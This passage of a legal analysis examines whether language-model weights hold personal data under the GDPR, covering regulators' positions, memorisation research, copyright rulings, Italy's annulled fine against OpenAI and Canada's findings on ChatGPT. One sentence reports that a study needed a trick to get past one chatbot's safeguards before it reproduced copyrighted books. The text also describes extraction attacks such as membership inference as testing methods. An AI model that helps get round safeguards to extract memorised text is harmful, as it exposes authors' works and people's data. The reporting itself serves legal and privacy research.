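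If this is right, storing a model is not processing personal data, and the accuracy principle does not apply to it. If a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, that person can still demand access, rectification and, where a ground applies, erasure, but only for the input and output. A company can also lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. HmbBfDI notes that the Danish regulator had reached a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report containing only aggregated results.

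The argument is flawed because it examines the pieces one at a time. A paper file on Mia Müller contains personal data even though none of the letters of the alphabet in it is about her. David Rosenthal makes much the same objection in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an analysis from the Swiss law firm VISCHER. Common models answer 14 June 1946 when asked for Donald Trump's birthday, and name Trump when asked who was born on that day. The date is not in the prompt for his birthday, and Rosenthal got it from GPT-4o directly, without the ChatGPT product. It must therefore come from the weights in combination, even if no single weight has anything to do with Trump.

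The legal step in the Hamburg commissioner's argument also looks too narrow. Under *Nowak*, information relates to a person if it is linked to them by any one of its content, purpose or effect. The commissioner's emphasis on function fits purpose best, but a birth date relates to a person by its content, whatever its intended use.

In a footnote, the commissioner cites an experiment that gives a reason to doubt the commissioner's own thesis. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, strengthened an internal feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then kept returning to the bridge whatever the prompt. The commissioner cites this as evidence that nobody can safely adjust single variables in a model. The experiment does show how clumsy such adjustments can be, but it also shows that researchers had found a pattern inside the model tied to one particular bridge.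 A model could presumably contain a similar pattern for one particular person.

The comparison with encryption supports Hamburg's position better. Encrypted personal data remain personal data for someone with the key, because the key restores the original in full. No key can do this for a model's training data, which is a good reason to deny that the model contains all of that data, but it could still contain some.

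### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and said that national regulators had no common position. The EDPB replied in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). National regulators should take "utmost account" of the opinion, but it does not bind courts.

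The board begins with models built to supply personal data about people in the training set. These models can never count as anonymous. Examples are a model tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training. It is arguable whether ChatGPT, a general tool that can still recognise public figures, belongs in this category.

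For all other models, the EDPB thinks personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, represented as mathematical objects. Information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that hides the connection, and this is nearly the opposite of the Hamburg position. Whether a particular model is anonymous then depends on the evidence. Using all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, there must be only an insignificant likelihood of

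- extracting from the model personal data about people whose data went into its training; and
- obtaining such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

Both conditions have to hold "for any data subject". The test therefore depends on the most exposed person in the training data, so a very low average risk is not enough. On a literal reading, any general-purpose model fails if it reliably outputs Donald Trump's birthday. Failing the test does not imply that the model contains personal data about Marit Oste. A regulator who finds that a model is not anonymous knows that the GDPR applies to it, but would still have to establish what personal data, if any, it contains about the person who complained.

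A company that claims its model is anonymous must provide evidence. The EDPB suggests that regulators look at how the company chose its sources, what it removed before training, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. It also suggests looking at how the company tested the model against known attacks. These include membership inference, which tries to establish whether a given record was in the training data, and attempts to make the model reproduce training text. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that particular attack.

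Ideally, a regulator would find risk assessments, the advice of the company's data protection officer, the web addresses of the sources, the ratio of training data to weights, and reports on who tested the model, when and with what result. If the regulator cannot confirm from the company's documents that it took effective measures, the regulator can find that the company breached its duty under Article 5(2) to demonstrate compliance. Under the Hamburg thesis, by contrast, a developer would have nothing to prove about its weights.

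A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download, because an unknown number of people could try to extract personal data from the downloadable model using unknown methods. The board also notes that measures aimed at a model's outputs may not stop someone who has the weights from extracting the data.

According to the last part of the opinion, when a model was developed with unlawfully processed data, regulators can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that is proportionate. They may consider whether a milder measure such as retraining would be enough, how much personal data is involved, how serious the breach is, and what is technically and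 financially feasible.

The EDPB discusses this power to order deletion only for models trained without a valid legal basis, and expressly leaves other breaches aside. A regulator could still use its general powers in Article 58 against a model that violates the accuracy principle, but deleting an entire model over one wrong birthday would be hard to defend as proportionate. Deletion would be easier to defend if a model kept falsely accusing private individuals of crimes after its developer had refused to act.

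The EDPB comes close to Hamburg's position on one point. In its view, if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, and the original breach does not make that operation unlawful. But Hamburg assumes that every language model is anonymous, whereas the EDPB wants this to be demonstrated.

### How much models memorise

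Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, has also taken a different view of the facts from Hamburg's regulator. The BfDI (2025) opened a public consultation on AI models in July 2025 on the premise that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Its head, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, wanted practical knowledge from developers and researchers to avoid "unrealistic and unclear regulations". No formal position based on the replies appears to have been published.

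Studies of books give the clearest evidence that weights can hold long stretches of specific text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) cut books into passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly. For Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, this probability was at least 50% for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book.

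To get 50 tokens in a row right half the time, a model needs to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. At 90% per token, it would succeed about once in 200 attempts. Coincidence and a good grasp of English cannot explain such a result, so for text like this, training leaves more than general patterns in the model. The corresponding share for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, was only 0.13%.

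An ordinary user can also get such text out of a commercial product. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave the models behind four chatbots the opening of a book and asked them to continue it. Without any trick to get round their safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed such a trick, and then generated some books almost in full. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue after reproducing about 4%. Newer models have replaced all four, but the Gemini and Grok results required no attack in Hamburg's sense.

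However, findings about a novel as famous as Harry Potter may not apply to the birth date of an obscure person, such as a bookbinder in Ghent. How much a model can hold about such people depends on its storage capacity. VISCHER estimates that training GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, compressed the text by a factor of 128, from 45 terabytes to 350 gigabytes of weights. This overstates the compression, because OpenAI had filtered the 45 terabytes down to less than one before training. The size of the weights file is also a poor guide to how much text a model can store.

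Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage capacity more directly in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained hundreds of small models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, on random strings of bits. These strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorised it until this capacity was full, then relied increasingly on general patterns.

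If the figure holds for larger models, which is a guess, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on some 15 trillion tokens, which leaves roughly 0.002 bits of capacity per token. Specifying one day in a century takes about 15 bits, so a model is very unlikely to retain a single mention of Oste's birthday in a local newspaper by default. But 29 billion bits could hold nearly two billion birth dates if the model stored nothing else, ignoring the bits needed to link each date to a name. Limited capacity therefore does not guarantee anybody's privacy, and what a model retains depends mostly on how often the training data repeat it.

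In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tested 15 models, with 410 million to 70 billion weights, on facts about 200 people. For each fact, the study compared the probability a model gave to the true value with the probabilities it gave to false alternatives, using several prompt wordings. The models ranked true values higher for people with a larger web presence, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. A politician's objection that a model contains data about her is therefore much stronger than Oste's.

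A correct answer about a person does not prove that the model's weights contain anything about her in particular, because the model may have guessed it from her name. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) found that GPT-4o generated 11 kinds of personal detail about ordinary users, including gender, hair colour and languages, with an accuracy of at least 60%. A stranger could guess many of these details from a full name, and so could a model that had never processed any text about the person. The output is still personal data even if the model guessed it.

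Hamburg's point about effort applies better to the researchers behind these measurements than to Oste. Researchers need the training data to work out which of a million outputs come from it. Oste already knows her own birthday, so she can type her name into the chatbot and check the answer without nine terabytes of text for comparison. Doing so would hardly count as disproportionate effort, and it is not a crime.

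### Two courts on copies in the weights

Courts hearing copyright cases have had to decide the closely related question of whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Two rulings in November 2025 reached different conclusions.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which OpenAI's models reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the matches to be a coincidence. It held that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed in the models only as probability values spread over the weights. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

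*Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided by the High Court in London a week earlier, concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Getty, a photo agency, argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability AI had brought it into the UK. The judge disagreed that it was an infringing copy, because the model did not store or reproduce the photographs and had never done so. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

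The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich court had evidence that the models reproduced song lyrics on request, while the London judge found that the weights held patterns learned from photographs but not the photographs themselves. A model can memorise one work and not another, as the results for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* show.

Neither ruling decides anything under the GDPR. A copyright claimant has to show a recognisable part of a protected work, whereas personal data can be a single date, so the GDPR is easier to trigger in that respect. But it is harder to prove that a model has memorised something so short, because a model with millions of users will guess many birthdays correctly by chance, whereas it would not reproduce a whole song that way.

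The Munich reasoning nonetheless counts against the Hamburg thesis. If a model can contain a text that exists there only as probabilities, it should also be able to contain a sentence about a person.

### Whether an invented fact is in the weights

The evidence so far concerns information that was in the training data, but a hallucinated statement may never have been there. Rosenthal of VISCHER tested this with Max Schrems, whose wrong birth date led to noyb's complaint against OpenAI. He asked GPT-4o in German for Schrems's birthday and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how likely the model is to pick a token other than the most probable one. The answer was 9 October 1987 at a temperature of 0, 14 October at 0.5 and 3 October at 1.0. When he asked for the "date of birth" instead, he got 11 October.

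Rosenthal infers that the month and year are in the model and the day is not. He compares the way the model produces the day to a simple program that combines random names with random dates. The program's output looks like personal data, but nobody could find any in its code. If he is right, the sentence a user reads can be inaccurate personal data even though the weights contain only part of it.

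Then he asked about "Maximilian" Schrems, and the model output 11 October with a fairly high probability. Perhaps the training data had linked the longer name to that date, or to the number 11 in some other way. So the answer to an access request could depend on which form of a name the company searches for.

This small test, a few answers at different temperatures, shows that the model had no single strong favourite, but not how its probabilities were distributed. A regulator with access to the model could learn more by comparing the probability of the disputed statement with its probability for invented people. If the model gave 19 May a probability of 40% when the prompt named Marit Oste and 0.3% when it named a bookbinder who does not exist, training would have left something specific to her name, true or false. If the probability were 0.3% in both cases, there would be nothing about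 her to delete.

The EDPB may see this differently. It writes that querying a model can yield "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred) personal data", which suggests that a wrong guess might count as something obtained from the model. However, its test of anonymity covers only people whose data was used to train the model. If no document about Oste was in the training data, the test does not cover her, even though a chatbot can still generate a place and date of birth for her.

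Rosenthal seems to have the better argument on this narrower question, since a model that would attach some date to any name does not hold a false date for every person on earth. Even on the Hamburg view, the false output is still personal data that the person can have corrected, and the company has to find a way to correct it although the weights contain no faulty entry to repair.

### Personal data for one company and not for another

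Whether model weights contain personal data may depend on who holds them. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the CJEU confirmed that the same data can be personal for one party and not for another. The case arose from the 2017 rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency in charge, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them that it would.

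According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach. The case concerned comments that an EU agency had collected and passed to Deloitte in coded form. The agency's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it knew then who they were, so what Deloitte could find out later was irrelevant to that duty. The court applied the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

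VISCHER had applied the same idea to models a year earlier. In Rosenthal's account, a prompt works like the key to a vault. A manufacturer that uses a model only to translate manuals has no reason to enter prompts about people, so the model contains no personal data for that manufacturer. OpenAI has to expect its users to ask about public figures, so for OpenAI the same weights do contain personal data about them. On this view, the many businesses that have a model on a server and never ask it about anyone would not hold personal data in its weights. This conclusion does not depend on Hamburg's claim that the weights are about nobody.

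The analogy with coded comments is imperfect. Deloitte did not have the list that matched codes to names, but the "key" to a model is usually the person's name, which anyone asking about her already knows. The relative approach therefore gives a company that runs a public chatbot little support for arguing that its model contains no personal data.

Rosenthal thinks such a company could go further and argue that its model holds no personal data about private individuals until someone asks about them. That is hard to accept, since people often look up neighbours, tradesmen and dates, and some ask about themselves, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen did. The exception would also no longer apply by the time anyone complained, because a person with a complaint has already seen the prompt and the answer.

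*EDPS v SRB* also weakens the idea that training a model cancels earlier duties. A company that collects web pages with names on them clearly holds personal data, and the court assessed the duty to inform from the point of view of whoever collects the data. If the company failed to tell people what it had to when it gathered the pages, that failure cannot be excused later by what the weights turn out to contain.

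### The attempt to change the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would write the relative approach into the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not realistically identify the person, even if someone else could. The member states opposed this almost from the start. According to IAPP, a leaked compromise text of 20 February 2026 dropped the new definition, and the member states also left it out of their October position.

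Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, supported the Commission's definition and complains that its substance survives in the May 2026 draft only in an explanatory recital, under which organisations should assess identifiability by their actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities. He also objects that the draft has the EDPB advise on when data count as anonymous, which lets a regulator influence the limits of its own powers. That institutional concern is fair, but the Commission's wording would probably have changed little for chatbots, since a company whose product answers questions about named people can hardly claim that it cannot identify them.

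The same draft also has a potentially more important clause on sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, that end up in AI training by accident. As Barczentewicz describes it, a company would have to erase such data once it identifies them. If erasure is impossible or manifestly disproportionate, for example because a model has memorised the information, the company would have to protect the data against further processing, inference or disclosure.

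If this became law, the GDPR would recognise that models can memorise personal data, which the Hamburg authority denies. It would also sometimes allow a company to leave this kind of data in the weights, as long as the company kept the data out of the model's output. Companies would surely argue that if this is enough for somebody's medical history, it is enough for a wrong birth date. However, the clause is about data that a company should not have collected, and it makes no exception to the right of rectification.

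White reports that the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position in late October 2026, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had proposed to the data protection and online privacy rules. Until the EU institutions agree, the existing definition of personal data applies, along with the EDPB's case-by-case test.

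## Italy's fine, its annulment and the move to Ireland

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, more than a year before Hamburg's regulator argued that model weights contain no personal data. The Garante's objection on accuracy concerned the answers that users saw, so it did not have to decide whether the weights contained personal data.

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative, and on 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, gives four reasons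 for the order besides the bug. OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, it had no legal basis for training on them, it did not check users' ages, and some of ChatGPT's output about people was untrue.

### The conditions for lifting the ban

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and began to negotiate. On 11 April the regulator agreed to suspend the ban if the company met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI, among other things, to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, let people object, introduce an age check and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

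The third condition, on false statements, required OpenAI to put a tool on its website through which people could "request and obtain" the correction of data about them that ChatGPT had processed incorrectly when generating text. Where correction was "not possible according to state-of-the-art technology", OpenAI had to let them have their data erased instead. The condition also covered people who had never used ChatGPT, which is important because a false answer is often about someone other than the user. It did not specify whether OpenAI had to erase the data from the training documents, the weights or only the output.

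On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had complied. On correction, it said only that it was still researching the matter and that people could meanwhile write to a dedicated email address or use its form for objections and erasure. ChatGPT still returned to Italy, and the Garante never charged OpenAI with failing the condition on correction. In 2024 the EDPB taskforce observed that OpenAI steers people from rectification to erasure. The Garante had already allowed that fallback, but only where correction was technically impossible.

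OpenAI described its method more fully in November 2023 and at a hearing in April 2024. It first tries to correct the error by training the model further. If that fails, it filters the output to remove the personal information. When someone asks for erasure, it also avoids using the data to train future models. The published decision gives no figures on how often further training worked. Later that April, noyb filed its complaint on behalf of Max Schrems, after OpenAI had told him it could not correct his birth date.

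The Garante also asked how OpenAI handles requests to rectify information from news reports. OpenAI replied that it tells users the cutoff date of each model's data. That may be enough for information that has gone out of date, such as a former job, but it doesn't help with information that was never true. At the same hearing, OpenAI argued that data "dematerialise" once software has split them into tokens for training. The Garante did not respond to this argument, which resembles the one Hamburg's regulator published three months later.

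### How the lead-authority rule works

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had a new main regulator. Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each national authority is responsible for its own country, so a company with no establishment in the EU can face all of them at once. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023, so the Garante could act alone.

Article 56 changes this for a company with a main or single establishment in the EU. The company answers only to its lead authority for cross-border processing, which includes processing that substantially affects people in more than one member state. Lawyers call this arrangement the one-stop shop.

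The lead authority runs the investigation and, under Article 60, sends a draft decision to other regulators, who have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept a relevant and reasoned objection, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. If Marit Oste complained in Ghent and her complaint failed in Dublin, the Belgian authority would formally reject it, so that she could challenge the rejection in a Belgian court.

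A national authority may still handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, and it may act if the lead authority declines to. Under Article 66 it can also take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. To ban ChatGPT again today, Italy would probably have to use Article 66.

OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, but the subsidiary did not take over as the provider of ChatGPT in Europe until 15 February 2024. The Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment the same day. The Garante had formally charged OpenAI on 26 January. Those charges cannot have prompted the move, because OpenAI's new privacy policy, dated 15 December 2023, was already due to take effect on 15 February, but the earlier investigations may well have done. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory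 scrutiny* interpreted the move as an effort to reduce friction with regulators across the EU.

### What the fine was for

The Garante decided the case on 2 November 2024 and published the decision on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found five breaches:

- OpenAI had reported the March 2023 bug to the Irish regulator but not to the Garante, although the bug potentially affected 440 people in Italy.
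- It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT.
- Its privacy policy did not tell people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, that it trained models on their data.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had run the 2023 information campaign without agreeing the content with the Garante, and in a form unlikely to reach the general public.

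The first breach cost €320,000 and the last €5.68 million. The Garante set a joint fine of €9 million for the other three.

The Garante did not include accuracy among the breaches it found. The part of the decision that orders OpenAI to pay does not list Article 5(1)(d), which appears among the decision's orders only in the instruction to send that part of the file to Ireland. Readers can easily get the opposite impression because the Garante had charged OpenAI with violating the article, and it discusses the charge in a chapter whose heading translates as "the violations established". *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) includes the accuracy principle in an opening list of the provisions that OpenAI violated, but later explains correctly what happened to the charge.

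The Garante distinguished completed breaches from continuing ones. In its view, OpenAI's failure to identify a legal basis was complete on the day it launched ChatGPT in Europe. It classed the alleged inaccuracy as a continuing breach because OpenAI was still working on accuracy and the Garante considered the legal question far from resolved. It therefore treated that breach as still under way on 15 February 2024 and a matter for the new lead authority. For the same reason, it left Ireland to decide whether OpenAI could rely on legitimate interests for training.

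In defending its accuracy, OpenAI had pointed to its warnings to users and to a November 2023 study that found a lower hallucination rate in its models than in those of its main competitors. It said that no language model could be completely accurate, and that it was making ChatGPT more accurate to make it more useful, not because anyone should rely on it as an accurate source. The last argument is difficult to accept for statements about people, because a more accurate answer about Schrems's birthday is useful mainly to someone who intends to rely on it.

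The Garante did not rule on any of this. The closest it came to taking a position in the decision was to repeat the taskforce's view of warnings.

### Why the court annulled the decision

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, which was that the Garante had already lost the power to make it.

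The GDPR has no express rule for what happens when a company acquires a main establishment in the middle of a case. The judge, Damiana Colla, therefore relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which she treated as an authoritative guide although it is not binding. Under the opinion, an authority must hand over a pending case to the new lead authority unless it has already adopted a final decision. Colla accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings in January 2024, but she found that it should have transferred them to the Irish authority that February instead of continuing for almost nine months.

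The Garante replied that the duty to transfer applies only to continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the questions in its opinion "mainly" concern such breaches. Colla read "mainly" as describing how often such cases arise. A long-running breach is more likely to overlap with a change of establishment, but a company can also move while an authority is still investigating one that has ended.

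The judge also objected on practical grounds. If jurisdiction depended on the type of breach, an authority would have to decide part of the merits before it knew whether it could hear the case. One investigation could also be divided between two regulators, as this one had been. The Garante argued that the law in force at the time of the breach should apply, but the judge answered that the facts had changed, not the law. She noted that other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

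Her rule is easier to apply than the Garante's, since the date of a final decision is rarely in doubt, whereas lawyers can argue for years about whether a breach is complete. But it lets a company under investigation change its regulator by establishing itself in another country before the final decision. The Garante's distinction would have limited this, but it would not have helped people with a complaint about accuracy. A chatbot that can still repeat a false statement is a continuing problem, so the accuracy charge would have gone to the Irish regulator under either rule.

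The court did not rule on the other nine grounds, which included challenges to each of the five breaches and to the size of the fine. The judgment therefore does not clear OpenAI of any of the breaches. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in its summary *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the same allegations, but considers the outcome in practice a defeat for the Garante on the merits.

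When the judgment came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). No appeal has come to light since, and the annulment is the last entry in the timeline of Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The Garante has removed the decision from its website but says the removal is temporary.

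### Critics and defenders of a single regulator

Much of the criticism of the lead-authority rule concerns Ireland, because so many technology companies have set up there. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Shifts EU Data Privacy Responsibility to Dublin Office* says they chose Ireland largely for tax reasons, but adds that the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, has gained a reputation for leniency.

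This charge, if meant generally, is hard to reconcile with the size of the regulator's fines. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* lists €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, including €530 million in 2025 against TikTok for transferring Europeans' data to China. But none of the four final decisions the regulator issued in large inquiries that year was about a chatbot's statements.

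The Cross-Border Data Forum article criticises the lack of formal decisions on ChatGPT from regulators outside Italy. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations in 2023. The article reports that, shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another EU regulator said its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently. By March 2026 no other authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The article suggests that OpenAI's move to Ireland absorbed or froze several of the investigations. It argues that informal pressure can improve one company's practices, but only formal decisions set precedents that show the rest of the market what the law requires.

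The same article also makes a good case for the Irish approach. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and filters on the output. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court over X's use of posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Neither case involved a fine. The Italian ban also led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, well before the Italian regulator had set a fine.

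There is also a technical argument for a single regulator. OpenAI generally runs the same model in every member state, so it could hardly obey both an order from one authority to retrain the model on the true facts about a person and an order from another to remove that person altogether. But a lead authority prevents contradictory orders only if it makes a decision that the others can accept. Ireland's successes with Meta and X concerned the collection of training data, and no comparable result on false statements is known.

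### A settled complaint about access

The Irish regulator has closed at least one complaint against OpenAI. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns a person in the Netherlands whose name the regulator has redacted. The complaint was about access, not accuracy, but people who want to trace a false statement often have to start with an access request.

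On 17 June 2023 this person asked OpenAI which categories of their data it had processed, and requested a copy of everything it had used to train any model and the legal ground for using it. They also asked which third parties had supplied or received the data, and whether OpenAI considered any of its processing to fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. OpenAI's reply did not satisfy them, and in October they complained to the Dutch authority. In April 2024 the authority passed the complaint to the Irish regulator, which wrote to OpenAI that September.

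OpenAI sent a fuller answer on 16 October 2024, with a copy of the personal data it held and general information about its training and its use of public web pages. The complainant replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied because OpenAI did not make their data easy to access. They also raised their right to object to training on their data, including information about them that search engines can find.

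In its next letter, dated 4 November, OpenAI explained that it could not provide everything because its training data are unstructured, meaning that it has not linked the information in them to particular identities, and it has no index, like a search engine's, for looking people up. It can search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

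An email address is a particularly poor way to find what a model may have learned about a person. The newspaper profile with Oste's birthday probably doesn't include her email address, and most articles about a politician wouldn't include theirs. OpenAI is right that no search would find everything. A search for a common name returns pages about other people, and a page can describe someone without naming them. But nothing in the record shows that OpenAI searched for the complainant's name, alone or with a town or an occupation.

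Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that cannot readily connect data to a person need not collect more information just to identify them, but the person can supply details that make identification possible. Oste could send OpenAI the web address of her profile and ask whether that page was in the training data. The Irish regulator did not discuss Article 11 in its record or rule on whether searching for an email address is enough.

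The Irish regulator did not have to rule on the complaint because it treated it as settled. Irish law requires the regulator to consider first whether the parties are likely to settle amicably within a reasonable time, and the regulator considers disputes between consumers and service providers over access requests especially suitable for this. After OpenAI's November letter, it considered that the company had provided the requested data. It asked the complainant to say by a certain date if they were dissatisfied, and heard nothing more. Under section 109(3) of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, a complaint that the parties have resolved amicably counts as withdrawn, and the regulator closed the file on 9 May 2025.

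The complainant may have been content with the second letter, or may have given up almost 23 months after making their request. A regulator with thousands of complaints needs some way to close those that nobody is pursuing. But according to the record, the parties resolved the complaint "in its entirety". That is a strong conclusion to draw from silence when the complainant's last recorded message expressed dissatisfaction.

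Complaints to the Irish regulator often end in settlement. In 2025 it concluded 208 cross-border complaints and reported 163 amicable resolutions through the EU cooperation procedure, 41% more than the year before. A settlement can get a person their data sooner than a formal decision would, but it produces no ruling that later complainants can cite.

### What Ireland has decided on accuracy

So far the Irish regulator has published no decision on whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breach the accuracy principle. None of the new inquiries it announced in 2025 was about OpenAI. They concerned a children's hospital, TikTok's transfers of data to China and X's use of Europeans' data to train AI.

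The Garante's accuracy charge may be the easiest of the pending matters to neglect, because the Garante opened the investigation itself and there is no complainant to press for an answer. Schrems and Arve Hjalmar Holmen, by contrast, can go to court under Article 78 of the GDPR if the responsible authority does not handle their complaints or leaves them without news for three months. They also have the support of noyb, which is unlikely to let a deadline pass without objecting.

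In Schrems's case, the Austrian regulator warned in May 2024 that it would send the complaint to Ireland if conciliation failed. noyb unsuccessfully asked it not to apply the one-stop shop. Canada's regulators, who were not bound by such an arrangement, published full findings on ChatGPT in 2026.

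## Canada's 2026 findings on ChatGPT

In Canada, a company can answer to both the federal privacy commissioner and provincial regulators. In April 2023, the federal commissioner's office began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. A month later, it closed that investigation and opened a wider one with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four offices published their findings on 6 May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) and the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026) are the same report under two titles.

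The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. The regulators read OpenAI's submissions, interviewed several of its employees and tested the chatbot in a federal laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI did not let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, so neither model was in use when the findings came out.

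The regulators asked whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to ensure the accuracy of "the information it generates about individuals". The accuracy requirement therefore covers hallucinated answers, regardless of what the model's weights contain. OpenAI argued that privacy law does not cover answers people use for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators replied that this exemption protects individuals, such as someone who looks up a neighbour, not the company providing the service.

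### Four laws with different accuracy duties

Each office applied its own law. The federal one is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA).

| Law | When personal information has to be accurate | Finding on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal (PIPEDA) | Always, as far as "is necessary for the purposes for which it is to be used" | Breach |
| Alberta | Always, but the organisation only has to make a reasonable effort, to the extent reasonable for its purposes | Breach |
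| British Columbia | When the organisation is likely to use it for a decision affecting the person, or to disclose it to another organisation | Breach in those situations |
| Quebec | When a business uses it for a decision about the person | No finding |

Suppose Marit Oste lived in Canada and a customer asked ChatGPT for her birthday. The federal and Alberta duties could apply to the answer. British Columbia's duty probably would not, because the customer is not an organisation and is not deciding anything about her, but it might if an insurance company asked.

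Quebec's accuracy rule is the narrowest because it covers only information used to make decisions about people. The regulator saw no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information in this way, so it made no finding. A neighbour believing the invented story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen would not count as such a decision. Someone in Holmen's position would still have Quebec's separate right to correction.

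Like the GDPR's accuracy principle, the federal test ties accuracy to purpose. OpenAI responded much as it had in Europe, describing its purpose as producing relevant text by predicting the next word. The regulators looked instead at the uses OpenAI allows. Its policies let businesses use ChatGPT to support decisions about jobs or loans, as long as a human reviews them, and let anyone ask for a person's biography. OpenAI permits people to use ChatGPT both for wedding speeches and for assessing housing applications, which requires more accuracy.

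This answers the plausible-text argument better than the EDPB taskforce's point about what users are likely to believe, because a company can hardly say that users have misunderstood its product when its own policies allow them to use it that way.

### What OpenAI had measured

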